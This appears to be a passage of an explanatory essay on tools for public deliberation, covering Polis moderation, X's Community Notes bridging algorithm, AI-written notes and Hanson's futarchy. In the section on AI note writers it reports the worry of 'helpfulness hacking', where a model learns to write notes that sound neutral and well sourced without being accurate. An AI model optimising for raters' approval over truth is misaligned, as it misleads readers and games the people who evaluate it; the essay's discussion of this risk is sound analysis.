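The same page gives better advice when it tells moderators to split statements that contain two ideas. One of the most popular Uber statements combined "Safety is the top priority" with proposals on driver vetting, passenger rights and driver benefits, so a vote for it could have been a vote for any of these.

Some organisers try to keep doubtful claims out altogether. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* rules tell people to stick to their values and experiences. Moderators reject factual claims they can't easily verify, or edit them to keep only the sentiment. The Crowd Wisdom Project bars misinformation but lets people appeal.

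These rules would stop the rumour about shop trade, but they would also make the moderator judge every factual claim. "The traffic will just move to Mill Lane" is a forecast that nobody can easily verify, so a moderator might change it to "I don't want more traffic on Mill Lane". Mill Lane's residents would then have a complaint on record instead of a prediction that an engineer could test. A moderator who removes such a claim should pass it to whoever is collecting the facts.

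Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers wrote a median of 23 seed statements before opening the vote. About half of the organisers required approval for each new statement. Moderators rejected around 45% of participants' statements, although a few very large conversations account for much of that. The software doesn't notify people when a moderator rejects their statement.

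### The order of the statements and the number of groups

The formula Polis uses to choose which statements to show also affects which facts people see. It favours statements that are new, that separate the groups, or that people agree with. Gelauff calculates that, other things being equal, a statement with ten agreements and no disagreements is 121 times as likely to come up next as one with ten disagreements and no agreements. (The estimated rates of agreement are 11/12 and 1/12, and the formula squares them.) If the accountant posts the true figures on shop trade and the first voters all disagree because they believe the rumour, few others may see the correction.

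This formula wasn't in use for the Uber vote, and a bug disabled it between March 2025 and July 2026. But even with a random order, people miss many statements. In conversations that accepted many new statements, the typical participant voted on only 15% of those available.

The groups on the Polis map are less reliable than they look. Polis always looks for at least two, so a town in complete agreement would still appear divided. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, the number of groups differed from the published number in 42 of them. Neither count is necessarily right, but the consensus score depends on which one is used. A statement that every group supports at 0.8 scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

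In the Uber vote, the two directions on the map captured about 28% of the variation in votes. The main one, for or against Uber, accounted for 22%. That division was real, but it reflected only part of what people thought.

### Can a language model keep the kinds apart?

A language model can analyse the text of the statements, which Polis's mathematics can't. Since 2023, Polis's makers have considered using such models to facilitate, moderate and summarise conversations. In Bowling Green, where residents also voted on short ideas, Jigsaw used a language model to write the public report.

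There is still little evidence on how well this works. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) noted that governments were more enthusiastic than researchers about using models to summarise consultations, and that few results had appeared. In 2025, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that model-written summaries tend to under-represent minority positions. If the minority includes the only people who have seen the shop figures, a summary could leave out their factual correction as well as their disagreement.

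No published evaluation appears to test whether summaries of Polis-style votes separate factual claims from preferences. The vote on the rumour shows how a summary could fail to do this.

| Possible summary | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Most people in both groups believe that the next town permanently lost a third of its shop trade." | None, as a report of the vote, though it should add that the claim is false |
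| "Closing the street would cost shops a third of their trade." | Turns a belief about another town into a finding about this one |
| "Residents put trade first." | Turns a factual belief into a value |

The second and third versions are shorter and read better, so a model optimized for smooth prose may well produce them instead. Researchers could test this by giving models the same vote totals for a false claim, a feeling and a proposal, and counting how often the summaries turn one kind of statement into another.

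A model could also suggest a label for each new statement before anyone votes, for the statement's author to confirm. Polis could then offer different buttons for different kinds of statement. "Nine thousand cars a day use that street" would get "true", "false" and "don't know". The software would leave it out of the consensus score and send it to somebody with access to the traffic counter. "Close it from May to September" would keep the existing buttons. For "That street isn't safe", the author could split the statement in two, or leave it whole and accept that a vote for it might mean several things.

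## Can agreement across political divides settle factual questions?

A traffic counter can settle how many cars use a street, but no instrument can settle most disputed claims, and people often disagree about which experts to trust. X, formerly Twitter, relies on a crowd instead. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) reports that Meta, YouTube and TikTok have launched similar programmes. Crowds therefore now decide many factual disputes, although they aren't asked directly whether a note is true.

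### How a note gets published

Contributors to Community Notes must have used X for at least six months, verified a phone number and followed the site's rules (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). Newcomers can only rate other people's notes. They can write their own once their rating score reaches 5, and the score rises when their rating of a note matches the system's eventual verdict on it. X says its staff can't edit the notes.

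Raters call each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. At first, X published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, explain that contributors tended to favour notes from their own political side, so a large enough group could push its notes through. In early 2022, the company switched to a bridging algorithm. Its designers, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that person *u* will give note *n* as

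$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and *i_u* is how lenient this rater is. *f_u* and *f_n* represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the software estimates from past ratings without data on anyone's politics. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's own term, *i_n*, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain.

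The software finds the numbers that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. It penalizes the note's own term five times as heavily as the note's viewpoint, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible.

The system shows a note if the note's own term is at least 0.40 and labels it "not helpful" if the term is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between are labeled "needs more ratings". A note must have at least five ratings, from people who have each rated at least ten notes. The live system also uses several additional models and requires a note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). In November 2025, after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine scores, according to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's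 moderation decisions.

### Four notes on one rumour

Suppose somebody on X repeats the rumour that the neighbouring town permanently lost a third of its shop trade. Ninety cyclists and ten drivers rate four notes on the post. Based on their past ratings, the cyclists have a viewpoint of 1 and the drivers have a viewpoint of −1. The general tendency *μ* is 0.4, and no rater is unusually lenient or harsh.

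| Note | Cyclists | Drivers | Note's viewpoint | Note's own term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Takings fell for three months and then recovered." | Helpful | Helpful | 0 | 0.6 | Appears |
| "Wrong again, petrolheads. Takings recovered." | Helpful | Not helpful | 0.5 | 0.1 | Doesn't appear |
| "The council's figures show that takings recovered." | Helpful | Not helpful | 0.5 | 0.1 | Doesn't appear |
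| "Takings never fell at all." | Helpful | Helpful | 0 | 0.6 | Appears |

For the second note, the ratings require

$$1=0.4+i_n+f_n \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0=0.4+i_n-f_n$$

Adding the two equations gives *i_n* = 0.1, so *f_n* = 0.5. The penalties would change these numbers only slightly. Under the old 84% rule, all four notes would have appeared.

The bridging rule stops the insult, as its designers intended. Because these drivers don't trust the council, the rule also stops the third note, which is polite and correct. The fourth note is false, but it appears because both groups believe it. The calculation uses only the ratings, so a note's truth can affect the result only through how people rate it.

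If the other side doesn't rate a note, the effect is the same as if it had opposed the note. Had only the ninety cyclists rated the first note, their ratings would fix the sum of *i_n* and *f_n* at 0.6 but not how to divide it. The penalties would then assign one-sixth of the sum, again 0.1, to *i_n*, the note's own term. The note would stay hidden even if every driver would have liked it.

### What does "helpful" mean?

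A rater can mark a note unhelpful because it contains incorrect information, because it is biased, or because the post didn't need a note. The formula counts all three ratings as zero, although only the first is a judgment about accuracy. Whether a post needs correcting is partly a value question, as is check-worthiness.

Contributors openly argue about whether a post deserves a correction. According to Mohammadi and colleagues' review of the research, some write notes that begin "NNN", for "note not needed", to say that it doesn't. A resident might accept the accountant's figures on shop trade and still rate a note about them unhelpful, because the post was a joke or the note distracts from Mill Lane.

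Raters also have a reason to predict the verdict instead of giving their own view, because their rating score depends on matching it. In the original design, Wojcik and colleagues excluded anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This keeps out careless and malicious raters, but a rater who knows that a note is true and expects the other side to block it scores better by calling it unhelpful. Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be right or wrong independently, and this incentive makes that less likely.

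Bertani and colleagues suggest that unhelpful ratings are also an easier way to build up a score, since a rater can justify one with a single obvious flaw, while a helpful rating usually requires checking the sources. This might explain why the share of negative relationships between contributors rose from 32% to 39% after the switch to bridging. Contributors also split less cleanly into two opposing camps over the same period, but many new people joined then, so the algorithm may not have caused either change.

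### Are the notes accurate, and do they work?

There is no definitive record of which notes are accurate, so researchers mostly measure proxies for accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues report that contributors' classifications often match those of professional fact-checkers. *Community Notes* (2025), which compares the programme across languages, cites evidence that published notes tend to be accurate in at least some domains. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only notes that people wrote and the algorithm published.

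Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested whether notes change what people believe by showing Twitter users potentially misleading posts, some with a note and some without. In the April 2022 survey, people who saw a note that the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. But the researchers called a note "informative" if it reduced agreement with the post, so a persuasive false note could also qualify.

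The survey also asked whether the post was "accurate", and the notes made no clear difference to the answers. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that many readers accept that the specific claim is wrong but still call the post accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. The baker could likewise accept that those takings may have recovered but say the rumour is right about how councils treat small shops. A mediator that asks residents whether a statement is accurate may get an answer about the larger truth, so it should ask about the specific figure.

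In an experiment on the live site, seeing notes made people 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. But most notes arrive late or never appear.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Notes that X publishes | 10.85% of those in Andreou and Sirivianos's analysis |
| Posts with at least one proposed note but none published | 91% in one study that Mohammadi and colleagues review |
| Average delay before a note appears | 15 to 26 hours, depending on the study |
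| Audience a post has typically reached after 15 hours | 80% |
| Fall in reposts once a note appears | Nearly half |

If a note halves the remaining spread of a post that has already reached 80% of its audience, it prevents about a tenth of the post's total reach. This estimate is rough because reposts and audience aren't the same thing, and it leaves out posts that never get a note. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds that the share of notes the system publishes has been falling since May 2024.

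Part of the problem is a shortage of ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that the algorithm failed to publish 1.3% of helpful notes in simulations where every rater rated every note. In larger simulations where not every rater rated every note, it failed to publish more than 40%.

### What happens to true notes that one side rejects?

More ratings won't help a note that one side dislikes. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged this from the start, warning that in an extreme case the system might identify good notes only on trivial topics. But they said they had seen it publish good notes on contentious political and health topics.

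Later evidence is less reassuring. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of the accurate notes it examined about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. The group judged accuracy itself, and some raters would no doubt dispute its judgments. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 13-country study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that found that the system systematically leaves polarising posts around elections without notes.

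Andreou and Sirivianos also looked at which disagreements the algorithm can detect. X's model places everybody on one line, which mostly corresponds to left and right. They refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and added a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies, news outlets and official statistics. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

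Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse. But if the interpretation is right, a correction that relies on official figures can persuade people on the left and the right and still fail because others distrust the source. The third note about the shops failed for this reason. Adding the second line to the model wouldn't get such notes published, because their own terms would stay low, but it would let X see that the disagreement is about whom to believe.

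Organised groups can also vote against a note to remove the agreement it needs. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting an unsupported claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. The note earned a "helpful" rating in about three hours. The account that made the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later the note lost that rating. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but the Review found at least twenty other similar appeals.

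Bertani and colleagues describe a trade-off between coverage and agreement, since requiring more agreement leaves more notes undecided. This is a question of inductive risk. X treats publishing a bad note as much worse than withholding a good one, and Wojcik and colleagues say they chose this because bad notes could harm the community and the company's reputation. A health agency in an epidemic might reasonably decide that withholding a good note is much worse.

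### When AI systems write the notes

In late 2025, AI systems began writing Community Notes on X, while people continued to rate them. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examines 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 7.4% of these notes (31,464) but 13.9% of those that appeared in public.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share published | 18.0% | 8.9% |
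| Share published, among notes that reached a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Share published on political topics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Average number of linked sources | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| "Note not needed", as a share of unhelpful ratings | 50.6% | 42.4% |

Raters were much less likely to call the AI notes biased or speculative than human ones. Their most common complaint was that a note was unnecessary, which R Street links to AI writers' tendency to check posts that make no real factual claim. One AI note correctly said that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Another gave the true origin of a character in a joke meme. X lets AI accounts write notes only on posts they classify as misleading, so they can't say that a post is fine. An AI mediator that corrected every loose remark in a town's consultation would probably annoy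 people in the same way.

R Street's comparison is uneven because people can write a note on any post, while AI writers have to wait until enough users have flagged the post. The 88.8% figure also leaves out notes that the system blocked because their early support came from one side. These notes are often about the most contested topics.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI notes' advantage was largest for posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find.

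X nevertheless published a smaller share of these AI notes than of the human ones, 13% compared with 18%. The AI notes usually arrived later and attracted about half as many ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18, and the shares that would have been published no longer differed by a statistically significant amount.

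Both studies measure how people rate notes, and neither checks whether the AI notes were true. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, warned about this gap before AI systems began writing notes. Three of them work on Community Notes at X. They proposed the current arrangement, in which both people and AI systems write notes but only people rate them, arguing that trust in the notes comes from who evaluates them. They also suggested training models on the ratings that different kinds of people would probably give.

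Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model gets better at writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced without being accurate. The persuasion experiments described earlier make this plausible, because the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Li and colleagues suggest helping raters, for example by having one AI attack a note and another defend it.

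They also worry that AI writers could produce more notes than people can rate. R Street proposes letting AI systems rate notes too, giving their ratings less weight than people's. That might clear the backlog, but approval would then no longer show that people who disagree with each other had accepted a note.

### Would professional fact-checkers do better?

In 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its third-party fact-checkers with a system modelled on X's Community Notes. On its own *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, Meta says that it should not be one of the "arbiters of truth". Mohammadi and colleagues, drawing on work by Augenstein and others, write that professional fact-checkers try to establish the truth from evidence, while Community Notes looks for consensus among people with different perspectives.

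One argument for professional fact-checkers is that volunteers may not know enough to check a complicated medical or legal claim, and those who do may never see the post. The notes also depend on professional work. About one in twenty cites a fact-checking organisation, and the share is higher on sensitive topics. AI writers often cite Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact. If platforms stop paying for professional fact-checking, note writers may have fewer good sources to cite.

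The designers reply that professionals are slow, can check only a small fraction of posts, and aren't trusted by much of the public. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought that fact-checkers favour one side. A correct finding won't do much good if most of its intended readers dismiss it. This is a strong argument for using a crowd to choose which corrections to display, but a much weaker one for letting the crowd decide what is true. Public distrust of an epidemiologist may be a reason to present a result differently, but it doesn't affect whether the result is correct.

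R Street draws political conclusions from its data. It opposes European-style regulation of online content and wants federal law to override some state rules on AI-generated content. It also wants to keep Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, and wants Congress to fund the statistical agencies that notes rely on. The data best support the funding proposal, since notes disputing factual claims cited those agencies more than 3,500 times. R Street didn't compare Community Notes with a regulated system, so its figures can't show which works better.

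### Could a town use notes in its own deliberation?

In a consultation about the main street, residents could attach notes to factual claims and rate each other's notes. A delay of 26 hours would matter less than it does on X if the consultation lasted six weeks. A note also leaves the original remark in place. When the mother says that the street isn't safe, a note could add the police figures without ruling on whether she is right.

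However, the algorithm would have trouble with new raters. Goyal, Arora and Goel point out that it treats them as neutral until they have rated enough notes to reveal a viewpoint. If the town started with no history and the software put all hundred raters at zero, the algorithm would in effect just count votes, and the insulting note in the example would score 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and appear.

The town could instead infer viewpoints from residents' votes on proposals in Polis. That would identify who wants the street closed but might miss the disagreement that matters for a particular note, such as whether people trust the council's figures. The mediator should check for both kinds of disagreement.

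A town also can't leave a claim unresolved as easily as X can. If no note on shop trade wins agreement, X shows no note, but the council still has to decide about the street, and its decision will rest on some assumption about trade. In the example, ten drivers out of a hundred kept a correct note from appearing. People with a stake in the closure would have even more reason to block a note, because doing so might help them win. The council should therefore use agreement across the divide to find claims that need no further argument, and send the rest to somebody who can investigate them. This is close to Mazur's idea of publishing one list of agreed facts and another of disputed ones.

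It would also help to replace the single question about helpfulness with three.

| Question to raters | What the town does with the answers |
|---|---|
| "Is this note correct?" | Accepts it for now if both sides say yes, and otherwise has somebody check it |
| "Does it matter to the decision?" | Decides how prominently to display it, but keeps it on file either way |
| "Is the wording fair?" | Asks the author to rewrite it if one side says no |

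The drivers could then object to "petrolheads" without hiding the shop figures. Some people would still call a correct note incorrect because they dislike where it leads, as they did when Pew asked them to tell facts from opinions. Both sides will also accept some false claims, so an investigator should check a few of the claims they agree on, starting with the ones that would change the decision.

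Public corrections can also make people angrier. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which anger in the replies to a post rose by 13.2% after a note appeared. It may be better to list each disputed claim once, without naming who made it, and attach the notes to that entry, so that the baker doesn't find a correction under a remark about losing the bakery.

Nobody appears to have tested whether bridging picks out true claims in a group that has to make a decision. Before relying on it, a town could ask residents to rate notes on local questions whose answers are on record but not widely known, with some true notes and some false ones that favour each side. The council could then count how many true notes bridging rejects and how many false ones it accepts.

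## Can voters set the goal and betting markets choose the policy?

Someone who rates a false note as helpful on X loses nothing when the note is shown to be false. Under futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal for government, people would lose money for betting wrongly about the facts. *Futarchy* describes a country whose elected representatives define a *welfare measure*, the number by which the country will later judge its policies. People then bet on how a proposed policy would change that number, and if the bets clearly imply that the policy would raise it, the policy becomes law.

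Voters therefore answer the value questions in advance through their representatives, and traders, who could be people or AI systems, answer the factual ones. A rule then determines the action, so nobody votes on whether to close a street.

Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, bases his case on three assumptions: that democracies fail largely because they don't use information somebody already has, that betting and other speculative markets collect such information better than any other institution, and that people can tell, after the fact, a rich and happy country from a poor and miserable one. As evidence for the second, he reports that orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts, that markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight, and that betting markets beat major polls at predicting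 US presidential results 451 times out of 596. In a blog post, *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), the statistician Andrew Gelman objects that the comparison with polls is a little misleading, because a poll is a snapshot and not a forecast.

These markets forecast a single outcome, such as the winner of an election. Futarchy requires forecasting how the outcome would change if the government acted differently, which is harder.

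### One street, two markets

Suppose the town council defines a score between 0 and 1 that combines shop takings, injuries and noise, and promises to publish it in three years. It then opens two *conditional markets*. One refunds every bet unless the street closes, and the other refunds every bet unless the street stays open. In both, a contract pays £1 multiplied by the final score, so a score of 0.70 pays 70p.

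A wine merchant thinks the score would be about 0.66 if the street closed. "Closed" contracts are selling at 58p, so she buys a hundred of them for £58.

| What happens | She receives | Result for her |
|---|---|---|
| Street closes and the score is 0.70 | £70 | £12 gain |
| Street closes and the score is 0.50 | £50 | £8 loss |
| Street stays open | £58 refund | Nothing |

Because of the refund, she only has to think about how the town would do with the street closed. Purchases like hers push the price up until buyers and sellers balance, say at 62p. In the other market, "open" contracts trade at 55p. If the town's rule requires a gap of at least 3p throughout the final week, and these prices hold, the street closes and everyone who traded "open" contracts gets their money back.

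Hanson writes *W* for welfare, *N* for the new policy and *Q* for the status quo. The policy passes if, by a clear margin,

$$E[W\mid N] > E[W\mid Q]$$

This is the expected-utility comparison described at the start, except that one official measure replaces each resident's values and market prices replace each resident's forecasts. The teacher, the pharmacist and the carer no longer make the comparison themselves.

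Deciding what counts as a "clear" price difference involves a judgment about the burden of proof, since requiring a larger difference makes it harder to change the street. Hanson's example of a national rule would require a price difference at least twice the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. Proposing a policy might cost $100,000, refunded tenfold if the policy passes. He adds that markets could later approve easier rules for smaller decisions.

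Once the street has closed, nobody will find out what the score would have been if it had stayed open. The 55p estimate can therefore never be tested, even though the decision depended on it as much as on the 62p estimate.

### Choosing the number

Hanson calls the national measure GDP+. A simple version would average the square root of gross domestic product (GDP) over the indefinite future, discounting later years by a few per cent a year. The square root makes an extra pound count for less when income is high. A more complex version would divide people into groups by region, ethnicity, age or income, take the square root of each group's income, and add the results. Representatives could also include lifespan, leisure, the environment and happiness.

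These choices can reverse a decision even when all traders agree on the forecasts. The table shows invented forecasts of annual income for two districts, in millions of pounds.

| Option | Centre | Mill Lane | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the street alone | 36 | 16 | 52 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Close it | 49 | 9 | 58 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Build two crossings | 36 | 20 | 56 | 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 |

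If the council measures total income, closure wins. If it adds the square roots, the crossings win, and closure is no better than doing nothing.

The time horizon matters just as much. Suppose closure costs the shops £10,000 at the start and then brings in an extra £3,000 a year for five years. If the measure covers only three years, the benefits total £9,000 and closure is rejected, but if it covers all five, they total £15,000 and closure is accepted. Discounted at 5% a year, the five years of benefits are worth about £13,000 today, so closure is still accepted. At 20% they are worth about £9,000, and it is rejected.

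Defining a national measure also requires deciding who counts. Hanson mentions giving a relative weight of 10% to any person anywhere and 50% to allies, possible children, and likely immigrants and emigrants. He thinks population changes may be among the hardest things to deal with. Few voters have a considered view on how much a possible child should count, but the formula must include a specific weight.

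Representatives who can do these sums have a reason to pick the measure that gives the result they already want. Renn and colleagues kept interest groups from setting the weights because they expected this. Hanson considers a blatant case in which representatives who want a road add a large bonus to the welfare measure if somebody builds it. He suggests that courts could strike out such terms, and that at worst the country would return to something like ordinary democracy. A court could easily spot "plus 50 points if the main street closes", but it would have more trouble with a choice between totals and square roots, because both have respectable defences and neither refers to the street closure.

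Including happiness in the measure gives people another way to manipulate it. Gelman points out that if a survey affects policy, answering it becomes a political act, and opponents of the government may say they are unhappy to express their opposition. A Mill Lane resident who wanted the street reopened would have an incentive to report being miserable for three years.

### Can a formula hold what people value?

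The economist Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, raised a deeper objection in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), on the blog Marginal Revolution, when he wrote, "I don't think values and beliefs can be so easily separated." Cowen is also less committed than Hanson to the idea that facts can be separated from theories. He stresses democracy's expressive function and its ability to maintain public morale and cohesion more than its ability to find the best policy.

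Hanson answers several versions of the first complaint, including the objection that no single measure could include everything people care about. He proposes starting with GDP and improving it step by step. Anyone who wanted a change would point to real or hypothetical choices that the current measure gets wrong, defenders would point to choices that the new one gets wrong, and representatives would decide which mistakes were more tolerable. This seems a sensible way to write a measure, but it supports part of Cowen's argument, because people would be testing their stated values against their reactions to particular policies. They would have to think about the actions before they could finish answering the value question.

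Another worry is that a government judged by a number will neglect whatever is hard to measure, as teachers paid by test scores may neglect everything else. Hanson replies that teachers dislike noisy measures because their own pay is at risk, whereas market traders are close to indifferent to risk, so the measure can include rough estimates. In his example, independent commissions could rank the beauty and comfort of city centres around the world, and the median ranking could count towards a city's welfare. Such a measure would include the concern of the resident who said that a town centre ought to be somewhere you want to sit down.

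People may also discover too late that they left something out of the welfare measure. Hanson would let a second market veto a policy if it clearly forecast harm to welfare as representatives will define it a year later. Somebody who noticed that the town's score ignored ambulance delays could bet that the council would soon add them. But traders in this market would be betting partly on what the council will come to value, not only on the effects of policies. Hanson acknowledges that the second market might give more power to representatives with private information about likely changes to the measure.

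Claims about what the town owes people fit least well. "It's unfair to give Mill Lane the noise" might be true even if the town as a whole is better off. Hanson allows the measure to count some actions as good or bad in themselves, but he also wants courts to reject a definition that too directly implements a particular policy to achieve other measurable outcomes. If the council's measure heavily penalized moving traffic onto quiet streets, a judge would have to decide whether that was a moral principle or a way to keep the main street open, though for some councillors it might well be both.

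Hanson's best general defence of writing values down came in a debate with the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, who favoured having evaluators judge afterwards whether each policy had improved welfare. Hanson replied that people's case-by-case judgments contain errors too. A simple measure might smooth these out, as a simple curve through noisy data can be more accurate than one that passes through every point. That works if people's errors are scattered, but if the measure omits Mill Lane, every assessment that uses it will too.

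Cowen later told the Telegraph that he wouldn't want to run an entire government with prediction markets. In *Cowen Disses Futarchy*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson responded that every institution, including voting, is far simpler than the problems it must solve. This answers the objection that governing is too complicated for markets, but not Cowen's point about expression. Residents who lose a vote on the street have at least helped decide what happens to it, whereas under futarchy they would have helped elect the people who wrote a formula.

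### Two coins

The factual half of futarchy also has a problem, because a conditional price estimates how well things will go if a policy passes, which can differ from what the policy causes. Suppose the council privately knows whether a department store is coming to town and will close the street only if it is. Traders who know the council's rule will pay more for "closed" contracts, because closure would mean the store was coming. They might do so even if they expected closure itself to hurt trade.

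The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compares this to vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less often, so taking the vitamin won't halve anyone's risk. Dynomight had earlier compared the problem to observational studies in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and credits a 2015 post by Anders_H with first describing it in full generality.

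Dynomight uses two coins to argue that putting the market in charge doesn't solve the problem, even though the council's secrets would no longer affect the choice. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always gives the same result, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Traders can buy contracts on either coin that pay $1 for heads. When the markets close, somebody flips the coin with the higher price and refunds the bets on the other.

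Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, so it should have the higher price. But suppose traders expect to learn B's true nature before the markets close, and one of them buys a contract on B for 80 cents.

| Coin B turns out to be | Chance | B's price then | Coin flipped | The buyer of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 59% | Rises to $1 | B | Gains 20 cents |
| Always tails | 41% | Falls to $0 | A | Gets a refund |

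The buyer can't lose, even at 90 or 95 cents, so traders bid B's price up towards $1 while A's stays near 60 cents.

Real markets sometimes make mistakes. If there is a probability *α* that the wrong coin has the higher price at the close, the fair early price for B is the share of its flips that land heads:

$$U=\frac{0.59(1-\alpha)}{0.59(1-\alpha)+0.41\alpha}$$

With an error rate of 5%, this is still about 96 cents.

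Bolton Bailey ran the thought experiment as a real market and revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. According to Dynomight, whom Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A even though everyone knew A was more likely to land heads. The prices were right by the close. The early prices would have misled anyone who acted on them, but the rule worked because traders knew what B was by the time it applied.

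Dynomight therefore described a second version in which the rule can go wrong. Every day, somebody draws a random number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the markets, a 2 reveals B's nature, and other numbers do nothing, so the close and the reveal are equally likely to come first. Out of 100 such games, 50 end without a reveal. If B has the higher price, it is flipped in all 50 and lands heads in about 29.5. In the other 50, traders learn B's nature before the markets close, so B is flipped only in the roughly 29.5 games where it always lands heads. In total, B lands heads in 59 of 79.5 flips, so its fair price is 74 cents.

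The market therefore picks the worse coin in half the games. When A's chance of heads is 60%, that coin is only one percentage point less likely to land heads. But if A's chance were 70%, B's price would still be 74 cents, and the market would choose B, with a 59% chance of heads, over A.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts fixes this, as long as the market refunds bets when the price ends up too low. The refund is the same whatever would have happened, so two traders who disagree only about what would have happened in the cancelled cases will offer the same price, even though they disagree about how good the option is.

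### Is the order of events to blame?

Hanson agrees that both coin games produce badly biased prices. He calls the problem "decision selection bias" and says he has discussed it since 1999. He thinks the bias arises when traders set a price, new information comes out, and the decision then depends on that information. He recommends several ways to avoid this sequence.

| Remedy | On the main street | Drawback |
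|---|---|---|
| Let insiders trade | Councillors who know about the department store can bet, which moves the price before the decision | Other people may not want to bet against them |
| Announce the timing | The town decides at noon on Friday, using that morning's prices | Somebody may hold back news until Friday |
| Randomise some decisions | The town sometimes draws lots, and only those bets count | The town sometimes picks the worse option on purpose |
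| Hold a market before each possible decision, with "wait" as an option | Traders compare closing now, staying open and deciding next month | Each market needs enough traders |

The last remedy works for the coins. If we are sure to learn which kind of coin B is, and waiting has no drawbacks, then waiting gives a 59% chance of flipping a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of falling back on coin A. The overall chance of heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84%. If the market offered "wait" as an option, it should trade at a higher price than either coin.

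Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias* argues that the problem is also rare. In his example, traders wrongly favour keeping a chief executive because the board knows more than they do. He then varies the assumptions and finds that the decision isn't reversed in most versions. He suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the policies that markets approve, since not making a change usually does less harm than making a random one. This is meant to improve only the estimates of what happens if a policy is rejected, so the estimates for approval could still be biased.

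Even that may be optimistic. One reader asked whether the bets would have to depend on the decision being random, and the arithmetic suggests they would. If a policy has an even chance of approval, random rejections happen 2.5% of the time and ordinary ones 50% of the time. Fewer than one rejection in twenty is random, so the price of "rejected" contracts will still mostly reflect why markets reject policies.

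Settling bets only when the decision was made at random gives cleaner estimates, but it weakens the incentive to bet accurately. Suppose 1% of bets count and the town follows the prices the rest of the time. A developer who stands to gain £100,000 from closure could overpay for "closed" contracts by £1 million and expect to lose only £10,000. Anyone trying to correct the price would have to tie up a lot of money for a 1% chance of a profit.

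Critics also argue that traders can bring the bias back even if nobody outside the market has private information. Suppose the town will have a welfare score of 80 if the regional economy does well and 40 if it does badly, with equal chances, and that Christmas lights would lower the score by 2 points either way. Traders have some private information about the economy, and everybody expects the lights to win approval 80% of the time in a good economy but only 20% of the time in a bad one. The average score when the town buys the lights is then 0.8 × 78 + 0.2 × 38 = 70. When it doesn't, the average is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48. The lights are approved because they appear to raise welfare by 22 points, although everybody knows they lower it by 2.

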